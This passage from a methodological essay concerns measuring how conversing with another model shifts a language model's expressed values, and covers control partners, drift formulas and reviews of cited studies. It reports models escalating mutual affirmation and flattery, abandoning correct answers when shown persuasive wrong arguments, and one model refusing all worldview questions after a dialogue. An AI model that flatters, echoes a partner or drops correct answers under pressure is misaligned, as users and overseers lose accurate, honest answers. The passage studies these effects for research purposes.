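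It is less clear which part of the dialogue caused the rest of the effect. Of the seven models that talked with copies, including one without survey results, four reached the bliss pattern and three mostly did not. Dialogues that did not reach it still raised most scores on the 18-statement survey, so bliss cannot be the whole cause. The researchers also started some dialogues with an arithmetic problem, but only with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Even these dialogues made the model's answers safer on a separate test of harmful requests, so the researchers suspect that much of the safety effect comes from extended conversation in general.

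Claude Haiku 4.5, the model without survey results, answered all 42 worldview questions when it had no dialogue in its context and declined all 42 after talking with its copy. D(copy) does not exist for such a model. Dropping the refusals is risky if they are more common after one partner than after another, because the remaining conversations may no longer be comparable. A study should report the refusal rate for each partner next to the score.

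Free conversation between copies is also a poor comparison for a discussion of careers, because the copies may be writing about silence and gratitude by turn fifteen. The laboratory should give both pairs the same task and have a judge check that both stay on it.

Copies can reinforce each other even when they stay on the subject. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good. Each model answered alone and after a six-round discussion with one or two copies of itself. In dilemmas that involve harming someone directly, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high after discussion. The effect was largest for Gemma3 and Qwen3, while GPT-4.1 shifted significantly only in groups of three. In dilemmas with indirect harm, such as flipping a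 switch that kills one person to save several, ratings did not change significantly.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of talking with a copy, because the solo models wrote a single reflection while the groups wrote for six rounds. The groups were also told to reach a consensus, which gave each copy a reason to follow the other.

Keshmirian and colleagues' sample discussion shows how the movement can build up. Two copies discuss a parent whom an occupying army forces to give up one child or lose both. The first copy rates the choice 2, and the other rates it 3. The ratings then go 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 and stay at 6 until the end. Most turns praise the previous one and repeat its points, and several suggest a higher score. In its private reflection afterwards, the copy that began at 2 gives a 7. This is only one example, but Ko and Geiping found a similar escalation in style, where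 Gemini's habit of validating its partner grew into loops of mutual affirmation and Nemotron's certainty turned into repeated slogans. Measures of distance between texts can also track such movement.

In the moral discussion, the copies moved away from their first answer. A copy can therefore amplify whichever way the conversation first turns, even when that goes against the values the focal model starts with. If the achievement model concedes early that relationships matter, its copy may well agree and go further. The pull a would then be positive. With D(copy) at 0.7 instead of 0.3, the subtraction would leave 0.2 for the benevolence model, half of the effect measured against a neutral sibling. The laboratory cannot tell from D(copy) alone which way the copy pulled, so it needs at least one other control.

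### Whether to tell the model that its partner is a copy

The prompt has to describe the partner somehow, and the wording can change how the model behaves. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models play a repeated public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pool. They told the models they were playing against either "another AI agent" or themselves, and the difference in wording significantly changed the models' tendency to cooperate.

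Chang and colleagues' questionnaires also suggest that the label matters. In 93% of games, default gpt-oss-120b players agreed beforehand with at least 85% of the statements about cooperating with different AIs, but they agreed with that share of the statements about copies of themselves in only 14% of games. DeepSeek and Qwen showed a weaker preference for different AIs, and Llama showed almost none.

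*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of the label on persuasion most clearly. Seven models wrote arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In a fresh session, each model answered a question and, if it was right, read an argument for one of the wrong options before answering again. In both main conditions, the model read its own argument. The blind condition named no author, while the self-attributed condition added a note telling the model that it had written the argument in an earlier session.

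The models abandoned their correct answers 48.7% of the time in the blind condition and 55.7% of the time with the authorship note, a rise of 7.1 points when calculated from unrounded figures. The increase was 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B, which gave up 97% of its answers even without the note. Since the argument was the same in both conditions, the increase came from the stated authorship alone.

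If the laboratory tells the achievement model that its partner is a copy, D(copy) may include a similar readiness by the model to agree with itself. Conversations with the benevolence model would lack this effect, so the subtraction would mix the effect of the partner's values with the effect of the label. It is better to describe both partners in the same true words. Lopez-Sola and colleagues told each copy that it was in dialogue with "another AI agent", a description that would work for either partner. To study the effect of the label, a laboratory should vary it separately, with both kinds of partner.

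Nikeghbal and colleagues also replaced the model's own arguments with arguments from the other models, again without naming an author. In this comparison, which used only the longest arguments, the switch lowered the average rate at which models abandoned their answers from 50.2% to 48.6%. But Qwen3.5-4B changed its answer 10.2 percentage points less often for other models' arguments than for its own, while Llama-3.3-70B changed its answer 4.0 points more often. None of these differences reflects a partner's values, since every argument defended an assigned wrong answer. A similar difference between D(copy) and D(different partner) could therefore appear even when the two partners have the same values.

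The model that read the argument accounted for 76.7% of the variation in how often models gave way. The model that wrote it accounted for 12.0%, and the subject of the question for 9.3%. The choice of partner still matters when comparing D(copy) with D(benevolence), because both come from the same focal model, so differences between focal models drop out. The model that wrote the argument accounts for about half of the remaining 23.3%.

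Some of that half comes from skill at arguing. Arguments from GPT-5.1, Qwen3.5-35B and Gemma-4-26B made other models change their answers at least 57% of the time on average, compared with 24% for arguments from Llama-3.1-8B. Part of this gap arises because the other models argued against Llama-3.1-8B, the easiest model to sway, while Llama-3.1-8B did not argue against itself. Even so, a laboratory that replaces a weak model's copy with a stronger partner may also give the focal model better arguments, and would then see a larger shift even if the two partners had the same values.

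These experiments used one challenge per question and questions with a correct answer, so their percentages are weak evidence about a twenty-turn conversation on careers. The results did vary by subject, however. Averaged over the blind and self-attributed conditions, models abandoned 81% of their correct answers on moral disputes and 21% on elementary mathematics. The label and the quality of the arguments may therefore both have a larger effect when the questions are about values.

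## Measuring movement away from the self-paired baseline

Conversations between copies of a model can supply a baseline for what models write as well as for how they answer a questionnaire. If two achievement models tend to end a conversation one way and two benevolence models another, an experimenter can pair an achievement model with a benevolence model and compare where each ends up with its baseline. Ko and Geiping turned this idea into formulas and applied them to debates among seven models.

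The twenty topics ranged from the death penalty and corporate tax to zoos and Pokémon Go. On each topic, a model debated a copy of itself and then other models. Each debate lasted twenty turns, with one side supporting the proposal and the other opposing it. The researchers report results for 17 mixed pairs, counting the pair of Grok 4.1 and Qwen 3.5 twice because it appears in both orders. As checks, they also ran debates without assigned sides and repeated runs with different random seeds. After every turn, each model answered a six-item questionnaire about its stance, and a separate judge model later scored the turns for traits such as flattery.

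### Five formulas and a small example

The main measurements use embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, 384 in this case, and gives similar lists to texts with similar content. The lists work as coordinates, so any two texts have a distance between them. A debate about zoos would be far from one about taxes whoever was debating, so Ko and Geiping remove the topic first:

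topic-centred embedding = embedding of the text − average embedding for that topic

For each topic, write s(A) for the point where model A ends when it talks with its copy, and m(A|B) for the point where it ends when it talks with model B. Suppose A is the achievement model and B the benevolence model, and pretend that embeddings have only two coordinates:

s(A) = (0, 0), s(B) = (10, 0), m(A|B) = (4, 3), m(B|A) = (8, 6)

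Partnerward pull is how far A moves along the line from its own self-paired endpoint to B's, as a share of the line's length:

α(A|B) = [m(A|B) − s(A)] · [s(B) − s(A)] / |s(B) − s(A)|²

The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results, and the bars mean length. For the achievement model, α = (4 × 10 + 3 × 0) / 100 = 0.4. The benevolence model moves by (−2, 6), and its line to the achievement model is (−10, 0), so its pull is 20 / 100 = 0.2. A pull of 1 would put a model as far along the line as its partner's self-paired endpoint, and a negative pull means it moved away.

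Dominance is the difference between the two pulls:

dominance of B over A = α(A|B) − α(B|A) = 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2

Off-axis drift is the part of the movement that the line misses, again as a share of the line's length:

δ(A|B) = |m(A|B) − s(A) − α(A|B) × [s(B) − s(A)]| / |s(B) − s(A)|

Subtracting 0.4 × (10, 0) from (4, 3) leaves (0, 3), so the achievement model's off-axis drift is 0.3. The benevolence model's is 0.6.

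Pair contraction measures how much closer the two models end than their self-paired endpoints are:

C = 1 − |m(A|B) − m(B|A)| / |s(A) − s(B)|

The mixed endpoints are 5 apart and the self-paired ones 10 apart, so C = 0.5, or 50%.

Trait transfer uses the judge's scores instead of embeddings. For a trait such as flattery,

transfer from A to B = B's average score when talking with A − B's average score when talking with its copy

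### What the debates showed

Contraction averaged 23.6%. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano closed 68% of the distance between them, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended about as far apart as their self-paired endpoints (−1.3%). Ko and Geiping computed contraction separately for each topic before averaging. Averaging the endpoints over topics first would have raised average contraction to 44.0% and reversed the sign of dominance for seven of the 17 pairs.

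| Model | Pull toward partners | Off-axis drift | Spread of self-paired endpoints across topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.665 | 0.788 | 0.384 |
| Nemotron | 0.588 | 0.871 | 0.375 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.540 | 0.869 | 0.072 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.517 | 0.888 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.442 | 0.773 | 0.143 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.357 | 0.773 | 0.138 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.266 | 0.734 | 0.300 |

The last column is a variance, the average squared distance from the model's own mean endpoint.

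Claude Haiku moved least. Its dominance over its partners ranged from 0.54 for Nemotron to 0.04 for Qwen, which is too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, but it debated only GPT-4o mini, so its 0.665 may reflect that pairing as much as how easily nano moves in general.

Models also picked up traits from their partners. When Haiku talked with a copy of itself, commentary on the conversation made up about a third of its argumentative moves, far more than for any other model. When other models talked with Haiku, their share of such commentary was on average 15 percentage points higher than when they talked with their own copies. In a debate about phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two models had "actually stress-tested this consensus", and Gemini then started analysing the discussion as well. Gemini, Qwen and GPT-4o mini raised their partners' flattery by 0.08 to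 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Trait transfer compares averages over whole conversations, whereas D(P) compares scores before and after. Ko and Geiping also calculated a version of trait transfer closer to D(P). They took the change from the first three turns to the last three with partner A and subtracted the same change with a copy. The two versions can give results with opposite signs. Nemotron's partners agreed with it more than they agreed with their own copies (+0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1), but their agreement with it rose less over the conversation (−0.06). The second version is the right one for questions about change, because agreement rose in the debates generally, from 0.28 in the early turns to 0.69 in the late ones.

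Stances followed no single pattern. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to drift toward neutral from either side. In some debates, a GPT model assigned to oppose the proposal grew more supportive, while Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout. In debates without assigned sides, copies of the same model settled at a level that varied by model, with Grok on the supportive side and Haiku slightly below the midpoint. So even when each model's conversations settle into a stable state, models can differ in what happens to their opinions there.

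### How chance can look like pull

The average pull, weighted by the number of pairs in which each model appears, is 0.46, so the two pulls in a pair add up to about 0.91. This means the models nearly met along the line between their self-paired endpoints. But the total distance between them fell by less than a quarter, because most of the remaining separation was in other directions.

Chance alone can produce similar values. Suppose two models write in the same way, have no effect on each other, and differ only in where each conversation happens to end. Then s(A), s(B) and m(A|B) are three random points from the same distribution. When such points can vary in hundreds of directions, they tend to be about equally far apart, so they form a nearly equilateral triangle. In an equilateral triangle, a perpendicular dropped from one corner meets the opposite side at its midpoint and is 0.87 times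 as long as that side. The formulas would therefore give both models a pull of about 0.5 and an off-axis drift of about 0.87, even with no influence. The averages in the debates were close to these, at 0.46 and 0.82.

The formula for pull uses s(A) twice, as the point where the movement starts and as one end of the line. If a self-paired debate happens to end somewhere unusual, almost any other endpoint will look like a move back toward the partner. Trials of blood-pressure drugs have had the same problem. Many seemed to show that the drugs worked best in patients with very high initial pressure, but *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* notes that the association disappeared under appropriate analysis. Someone whose first reading was high by chance will probably have a lower second reading whether or not the drug works.

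The debating models were not interchangeable. Their self-paired endpoints clustered by model more than by topic, but only weakly. Grouping them by model scored 0.07 on a scale where 0 means no clustering and 1 means tight, separate clusters. Contraction was also 23.6%, when it should have been about zero in the imagined case. Chance therefore cannot explain all of the pull, but it may explain a good part of it.

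This bias would also distort the ranking, because a model with more scattered self-paired endpoints gets a larger false pull. In 12 of the 17 pairs, the dominant model was the one with the smaller spread in the table. This count doesn't measure the size of the bias, though, because some of the spread comes from real differences in how a model treats each topic, which would recur in the mixed debates and cause no bias. Gemini's apparent dominance of 0.33 over Grok is suspicious, since Grok's spread is four times Gemini's and the two models ended no closer together. Haiku's dominance over GPT-4o mini and Gemini is more credible, because Haiku had the larger spread in both pairs and the bias would have worked against it.

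The remedy requires little extra work. The laboratory should run each self-paired conversation at least twice per topic, using one endpoint as the start of the movement and the other to draw the line. It can also substitute a spare self-paired endpoint for m(A|B), calculate the resulting pull, and subtract it.

Ko and Geiping did something similar for off-axis drift, replacing the mixed endpoint with the model's self-paired endpoint on another topic. The change of topic alone gave a drift of 0.752, compared with 0.817 in the real debates. Based on the averages, movement along the line between two self-paired endpoints accounts for only about a quarter of the squared distance that a model moved, but only a small part of the rest exceeds what a change of topic alone would produce. They did not correct the pulls in this way.

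Contraction has a different weakness because the two mixed endpoints come from the same conversation, while the two self-paired endpoints come from separate ones. If a debate about tuition-free college turns to student loans, both models write about them, and the distance between their endpoints shrinks even if neither has adopted anything from the other. Comparing A's endpoint in one run with B's endpoint in another run of the same pairing would remove this effect.

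### Model-specific and value-specific influence

If better baselines confirm that Haiku moves its partners more than they move it, its influence would be model-specific, meaning that it appears when Haiku replaces another model, for whatever reason. That would not make it value-specific, because Haiku differs from Grok or Gemini in much more than values. Ko and Geiping attribute the endpoints to model identity and do not claim that the influence is value-specific.

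Some of what spread from Haiku has little to do with values. Its partners used more bold type, referred more often to being an AI, and wrote more closing phrases. An embedding or a judge can register all of these as movement toward Haiku.

A model's identity is easy to detect in its text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to recognise which of five chat models had written an answer. It was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words of each answer barely lowered the accuracy, so much of what identifies a model is which words it uses. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model rephrased or translated the answers, so content helps identify the model too. Those differences in content could include values, but the classifier cannot separate values from, say, a preference for long explanations.

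Models also pick up wording from whoever they talk to. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had sixteen models take over one speaker's lines in human dialogues from radio interviews, film scripts and everyday conversation. In 79% of the combinations of model and dialogue collection, the model reused more words from the previous turn than the human speaker had. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) reports a similar excess in real conversations between people and chatbots. When Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, prompted two models to write differently at the start of a conversation, their sentence structures grew more alike as the conversation went on. If the achievement model begins to write in the benevolence model's short, warm sentences, its embedding may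 move toward its partner's even though it still ranks promotion above friendship.

The opposite error is just as likely. Two texts that take opposite sides on a topic share most of their words, and ordinary embeddings often place them close together. *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza* gives the example of "The weather is good" and its negation, which conventional embedding models treat as highly similar. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) tested three newer models on retrieving arguments that either support or attack a claim. Even with the best model, 39.7% of the arguments returned were on the right topic but the wrong side. Further training cut this to 2% on similar material, though on another test set the share of arguments about the wrong claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%.

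Ko and Geiping used different embedding models, so these error rates do not apply directly. But their debates contain a similar case, in which Grok's supporters and opposers ended in similar regions of the embedding space while their stances stayed apart. A researcher with only the embeddings would have concluded that the two sides had come to agree.

### Replacing the embedding with a value probe

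The formulas work just as well on questionnaire scores. On a single scale, pull becomes

α(A|B) = [m(A|B) − s(A)] / [s(B) − s(A)]

In the running example, the achievement model's benevolence score ends at 3.4 after it talks with its copy and at 4.0 after it talks with the benevolence model. If the benevolence model ends at 5.4 with its own copy, the achievement model's pull is (4.0 − 3.4) / (5.4 − 3.4) = 0.3. The numerator equals the earlier difference, D(benevolence) − D(copy), because the achievement model started both conversations at 3.1.

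Dividing by the distance between the models helps compare pairs, but the result can mislead when that distance is small. If the partner ended at 3.6 with its copy, the same 0.6-point shift would give a pull of 3. The laboratory should report the shift in points first, and calculate a pull only for models whose self-paired scores are clearly different.

A single scale can't show off-axis drift, because scores can only move up or down. If the laboratory scores all ten of Schwartz's values, the drift can be measured again and is much easier to interpret than in an embedding. For instance, an achievement model might score higher on tradition after a conversation in which neither side favoured tradition. That would be a real change in expressed values, but not a move toward the partner.

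Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) give an example of such a measure in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*. They had pairs of models assign blame in 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one format, both models gave a verdict and an explanation at the same time, read each other's, and could revise their answers over up to three more rounds. A judge model then labelled each explanation with up to five of 48 values, such as personal autonomy or empathy.

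In debates that began with disagreement and ended with consensus, the overlap between the two models' values rose by 30% to 60%. Where they failed to agree, it rose by 6% to 17%. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also counted inherited values. A model inherits a value when it changes its verdict and then cites a value that only its opponent had cited in the first round. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash often inherited values of personal liberty from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 most often inherited empathy and understanding.

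These results concern values, unlike those on bold type and closing phrases, but they have no self-paired baseline because each main debate paired two different models. The judge's labels also vary: when it labelled the same explanations again with different settings, its two sets of values had an average overlap of 0.64, where 1 means identical. If the judge misses personal autonomy in Gemini's first explanation and labels it in a later one, Gemini can seem to have picked up a value that was already in its first explanation. Debates between two copies of Gemini would show how often this happens, and the laboratory could subtract that rate from the rate in the main debates.

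The same study is a reason to be wary of calling any model resistant or malleable in general. In the simultaneous format, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 3.1% of dilemmas against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini, while its opponents changed theirs in 28% and 41%. When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 conformed the most of the three. Each time another model had already given a verdict in the same round, the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose it were about nine times as high. Claude Haiku's low pull was also measured in only one debate format, so the laboratory should not assume Haiku would be as hard to move in another.

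A value probe, unlike an embedding, would show that the achievement model now expresses more benevolence. It would not show why, because the pull would still include any advantage the benevolence model has in arguing. To remove that advantage, the laboratory needs a partner that argues equally well and lacks only the commitment to benevolence.

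## Neutral partners, and what neutrality leaves in

To isolate the effect of the partner's benevolence, the laboratory needs a control partner that resembles the benevolence model in everything else. Researchers call several controls "neutral", but some match the model much more closely than others. Some use filler, which is meaningless text of the same length as the real conversation. Others use an ordinary model with no instruction about values, or tell a model not to take sides. The closest match is the neutral sibling, which shares the benevolence model's origins but lacks the value under test.

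| Neutral partner | What it matches | What can still differ | What subtracting it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler text | Length and number of turns | Topic, fluency and engagement | Effects of a long record, such as fading instructions |
| Model with no value instruction | Topic, length and usually fluency and engagement | Default values, style and skill at arguing | Drift from conversing on the subject |
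| Model told not to take sides | Topic, length and fluency | Engagement, and values that show in what it emphasises | Drift from conversing on the subject |
| Neutral sibling | Topic, length, fluency and most of the engagement | Default values that its training left in place | Drift, and effects of the partner's style and ability |

None of these partners is meant to argue for benevolence, so subtracting their effect leaves the effects of deference and exposure to arguments in the result. This suits a laboratory studying value-specific influence in the broad sense, which includes both.

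### Filler text of the same length

Filler text separates the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of its content. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut a real coding session of 1,242 turns at twelve points. They gave 23 models either a long stretch of the session or placeholder Latin with the same number of characters and turns. Each model then answered questions such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 3, where 3 meant the model disclaimed personal preferences in the way assistants usually do.

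drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the session. The content of the session made almost no difference to Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 0.88 after filler and 0.93 after the session. Its score after the session was one of the lowest, and would look like severe drift without the filler score for comparison.

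A filler control cannot show which content matters. In a larger test with 57 sessions, Ding and colleagues found that a shuffled session or an unrelated one changed the scores about as much as the original did. If the laboratory used only filler as a control, it would attribute to the benevolence model any drift that a sensible conversation about careers produces.

Meaningless text also affects scores. In the larger test, scores after a real session were 0.68 points lower than in a fresh chat but only 0.20 points lower than after filler, so the filler alone lowered scores by about 0.48. Ding and colleagues also inserted short exchanges after the session, none of which mentioned personal preferences. Exchanges about note headings raised the average score from 1.54 to 1.90, those about unit conversions raised it to 2.00, and those about numbered lists raised it to 2.16. A baseline that uses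 only one neutral text can therefore depend a good deal on which text is chosen.

The size of the drift gap also depended on the judge, with five judge models giving average gaps from −0.12 to +0.17 for the same sessions. The scores measure manner of speaking, so they are only indirect evidence about values.

### A partner with no value instruction

An ordinary chat model can discuss careers, which filler cannot. Liscio and colleagues used such a partner as their baseline. Gemma 4 31B played the user in ten-turn conversations with three focal assistant models about dilemmas such as whether to leave a stable job for a freer but less predictable one. In some runs, the researchers told Gemma to push for one of two opposing values. In others, they also steered the assistant toward either the same value or the opposite one. In the baseline runs, they steered neither model.

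After each reply, a classifier read the assistant's internal activations and scored the two values. Write Aₜ for the score on one value minus the score on its opposite at turn t. The researchers used two summaries:

average effect = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A₁₀) / 10

net drift = A₁₀ − A₁

A model's average preference and its net drift can have opposite signs. In the baseline runs, Qwen3-14B favoured self-direction over security on average, but its net drift was negative because the preference was strongest at the start. Net drift is the closer equivalent of D(P), since both compare the end of a conversation with its beginning.

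The table gives the net drift when the assistant was unsteered. A positive number means drift toward the first value in the pair.

| Assistant | Values | User with no value | User pushing the first value | User pushing the second value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Universalism / power | +0.97 | +1.09 | +0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Universalism / power | +0.51 | +1.04 | +0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Universalism / power | −0.01 | +0.80 | −0.24 |
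| Qwen3-14B | Self-direction / security | −0.87 | −0.70 | −1.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-direction / security | +0.33 | +0.44 | +0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Self-direction / security | +0.50 | +0.56 | +0.03 |

The assistants' expressed values moved in five of the six baseline cases, even though nobody was steering either side. This movement can hide the user's influence. Qwen moved 0.97 toward universalism with the uninstructed user but only 0.39 with a user who was pushing for power, so the push for power made a difference of −0.58. Without the baseline, the move of 0.39 would look as if the push had backfired.

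In five of the twelve runs with a pushing user, the raw drift went against the user's value. After subtraction, all twelve differences went in the direction the user was pushing. The smallest, such as 0.06, could easily be due to chance, because each figure averages only 25 conversations and results varied a lot between dilemmas.

A model without instructions still has values, which weakens this control. Besides leaning toward universalism, all three assistants favoured self-direction over security. When Liscio and colleagues steered the assistant and the user toward opposite values, the side that matched the assistant's default preference prevailed in 39 of 48 cases. A partner with no value instruction presumably has such preferences too. If it favours universalism, which is next to benevolence in Schwartz's circle, it may push the achievement model in the same direction as the benevolence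 model does. The subtraction would then remove some of the influence the laboratory wants to measure.

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gives another reason to expect a lean in ordinary conversation. In its simulated conversations, only 1.9% of the personas played by GPT-4o changed their value position by a strict criterion. Yet for every model tested, the population as a whole shifted toward survival values, which put economic and physical security first.

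### A partner told not to take sides

Telling the partner to be neutral fixes this less well than one might expect. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models play a person who either liked or disliked risk, then make an unrelated choice, such as between a tangerine phone case and a pewter one. In one condition, they also told the models that the person had no consistent colour preference. A model that followed this instruction could still choose tangerine more often than pewter, but how often it did so should not have depended on whether the person liked risk.

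Across 477 test cases of this kind, changing the first trait shifted the probability of the unrelated choice by more than 15 percentage points in 38% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. When the prompt stated a definite preference instead, this happened in at most 3.6% of cases. Models apparently follow a stated preference much more reliably than a stated lack of one.

Apart from the instruction about values, the two partners' prompts should be identical. If the laboratory tells its neutral partner to favour neither achievement nor benevolence, but also describes it as a cautious financial adviser, that description may bias what the partner writes about careers. Asking the partner whether it is neutral is a poor check, because Ren and colleagues found that models accurately reported having no preference while their choices still shifted.

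Other instructions to be neutral have had similarly weak effects. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), telling a model to be "neutral and unbiased" did not significantly reduce its preference for itself in two tests.

Even a partner that avoids taking sides can change what someone values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 people to give advice on real dilemmas. Three quarters of them first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to advocate any value or recommend a decision. The rest read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. On a six-point questionnaire based on Schwartz's values, those who had a conversation moved 0.31 to 0.43 points further toward personal goals, relative to social ones, than those who read the summary. The difference had nearly disappeared by the next task.

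People may react differently from models, so this is weak evidence about how far an achievement model would move. The chatbots' values also may not have caused the change in people's priorities. People in the conversation groups had to write messages about the dilemma, which could have changed their priorities whatever the chatbot replied. That effect is useful in a control partner, because the focal model also has to write when it talks with the benevolence model. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which neutral chats on an unrelated subject had no effect on people's moral judgments. The two studies measured different things, but they suggest that an off-topic neutral partner could set the baseline too low.

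A partner that never takes a position also tends to converse differently. It may ask more questions, list considerations on both sides and leave the other model to argue. D(benevolence) − D(told to be neutral) therefore includes any effect of having an advocate rather than a facilitator as a partner, as well as any effect of benevolence.

### The neutral sibling

A neutral sibling can have opinions and argue for them, as long as they don't concern the value under test. If the laboratory creates the benevolence partner with a prompt, the sibling's prompt should have the same form and length but describe another trait, such as a strong belief in keeping careful notes. Given the results of Ren and colleagues, even this trait may be linked to benevolence in the model, so the laboratory should try more than one trait.

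If the laboratory trains the partner, the sibling should start from the same checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) and train on the same questions, with the same number of examples and the same settings. Only the answers should differ. For instance, half of the sibling's answers could favour success and half could favour helping others. The sibling may still not be balanced, since Liu and colleagues found that trained models' answers became more lopsided than the training data, so the laboratory has to measure the sibling's values after training.

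To see why this partner is the closest comparison for the broad sense, take c (the effect of any conversation on the subject) and b (the pull of the benevolence partner's values) from the comparison with a copy. Add s for the effect of the partner's style and ability, and n for any pull from the sibling's remaining values:

D(benevolence) = c + s + b

D(neutral) = c + s + n

D(benevolence) − D(neutral) = b − n

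If n is zero, this difference equals value-specific influence in the broad sense, which is 0.4 points in the running example. A chat model from another developer would have a different s, so the subtraction would leave part of the effect of style and ability in the result.

The effect of style can differ even between partners from the same family. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one model reply to a forum post and a second model reply to both the post and the first reply. They used four models built on the same Llama-3.1-8B base, each with different post-training, and counted how often the second model's final paragraph contained a hedging phrase such as "perhaps" or "it seems".

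| First model to reply | How often R1-Distill hedged when it replied next |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill, trained on a reasoning model's answers | 34% |
| Meta's own instruction-trained version | 20% |
| Tülu-DPO | 16% |
| Tülu-RLVR | 16% |

The spread of 18 percentage points was larger than any hedging gap that Zhang and colleagues found among four models from different families. For the other three Llama models, the spread was 6 to 8 points. Giving the responders the role of a "thoughtful skeptic" still left a spread of 15 points for R1-Distill, so a shared role does not make up for different post-training.

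If the laboratory had trained its benevolence model from R1-Distill and used Meta's version as the neutral partner, it could mistake an effect of post-training for an effect of benevolence. The experiment measured hedging over a single exchange, so it does not show that values would shift by as much. The phrase counts also agreed only moderately with a judge model's assessment of the Llama replies. The two Tülu versions had nearly identical effects, so some differences in training clearly matter little. But the laboratory can't tell in advance which ones, so it is safer to repeat the whole procedure for the neutral sibling. Settings such as whether the model reasons before it replies should match too.

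### A sibling with the opposite value

The benevolence model may have influenced the focal model because it held a firm view on careers, and any firm view might have had a similar effect. Comparison with a neutral sibling can't rule this out. To test it, the laboratory can train a sibling toward the opposite value, achievement. If the focal model came from the same base model and training procedure, its identical copy can serve as this sibling.

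With D(achievement) = 0.3, the laboratory can divide the controlled effect into two parts:

directional part = [D(benevolence) − D(achievement)] / 2 = (0.9 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.3

common part = [D(benevolence) + D(achievement)] / 2 − D(neutral) = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1

The directional and common parts add up to the 0.4 points. Only the directional part reverses when the partner's value reverses. If D(achievement) had been 0.8, the directional part would be 0.05 and the common part 0.35. An achievement partner would then also have most of the apparent influence of benevolence.

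The directional part doesn't depend on the neutral sibling, so a hidden lean in that sibling cannot distort it. The common part is harder to interpret because it may come from the partners' firmness, from the focal model moving more easily one way than the other, or from the neutral sibling not being halfway between the two values.

Liscio and colleagues' results have this kind of asymmetry. Compared with the uninstructed user, a user pushing for security moved the three assistants by 0.24 to 0.47, while a user pushing for self-direction moved them by 0.06 to 0.17. The assistants already favoured self-direction, so they may have had less room to move toward it. But the uninstructed user may also have leaned toward self-direction, which would make a push in that direction look weaker. The baseline depends on the choice of user model, and the study used only one.

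### Staying on the subject

A neutral partner has to discuss the same subject as the partner it is compared with. *The Assistant Axis* found that models drift further from their usual assistant character on emotional or philosophical subjects than on practical ones. If the benevolence model discusses a user's fear of failure and the neutral partner discusses the layout of a CV, the difference in drift could be mistaken for an effect of benevolence.

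The same study suggests that matching partners on broad topic is not enough. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where a model's next reply fell between the assistant character and other characters, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for checklists, edits or technical explanations kept models in the assistant character. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature drew them away from it. A partner could send either kind of message in a conversation about careers.

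One of Liscio and colleagues' unsteered conversations shows something similar with values. The user asked Llama-3.1-70B whether to leave a secure job. The model's first answer was balanced, but it moved toward self-direction as they discussed boredom and regret, and Aₜ reached 1.38 in the seventh turn. When the user raised the risk of an empty bank account in the tenth turn, Aₜ fell to −0.22. If the last message has this much effect, a study that probes the model right after it may mostly measure how the conversation happened to end. The laboratory could have every partner end with the same message, or probe copies of the conversation at several points and average the scores.

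### If no partner is free of values

Every model trained on human text favours something, so the neutral sibling is never fully neutral. A partner with no stake in the subject may also be so bland that the focal model hardly engages with it. Researchers can still use the sibling as a control if they know how the partners' expressed values differ and keep their other differences small.

A judge can score benevolence in each partner's own turns, with the speaker's name removed, on the same six-point scale as the probe. This extends the check on whether a partner argues its assigned side. Suppose the laboratory adds a second neutral partner and gets these results:

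| Partner | Benevolence in the partner's turns | Change in the focal model, D(P) |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement sibling | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Neutral sibling | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Second neutral partner | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| Benevolence model | 5.2 | 0.9 |

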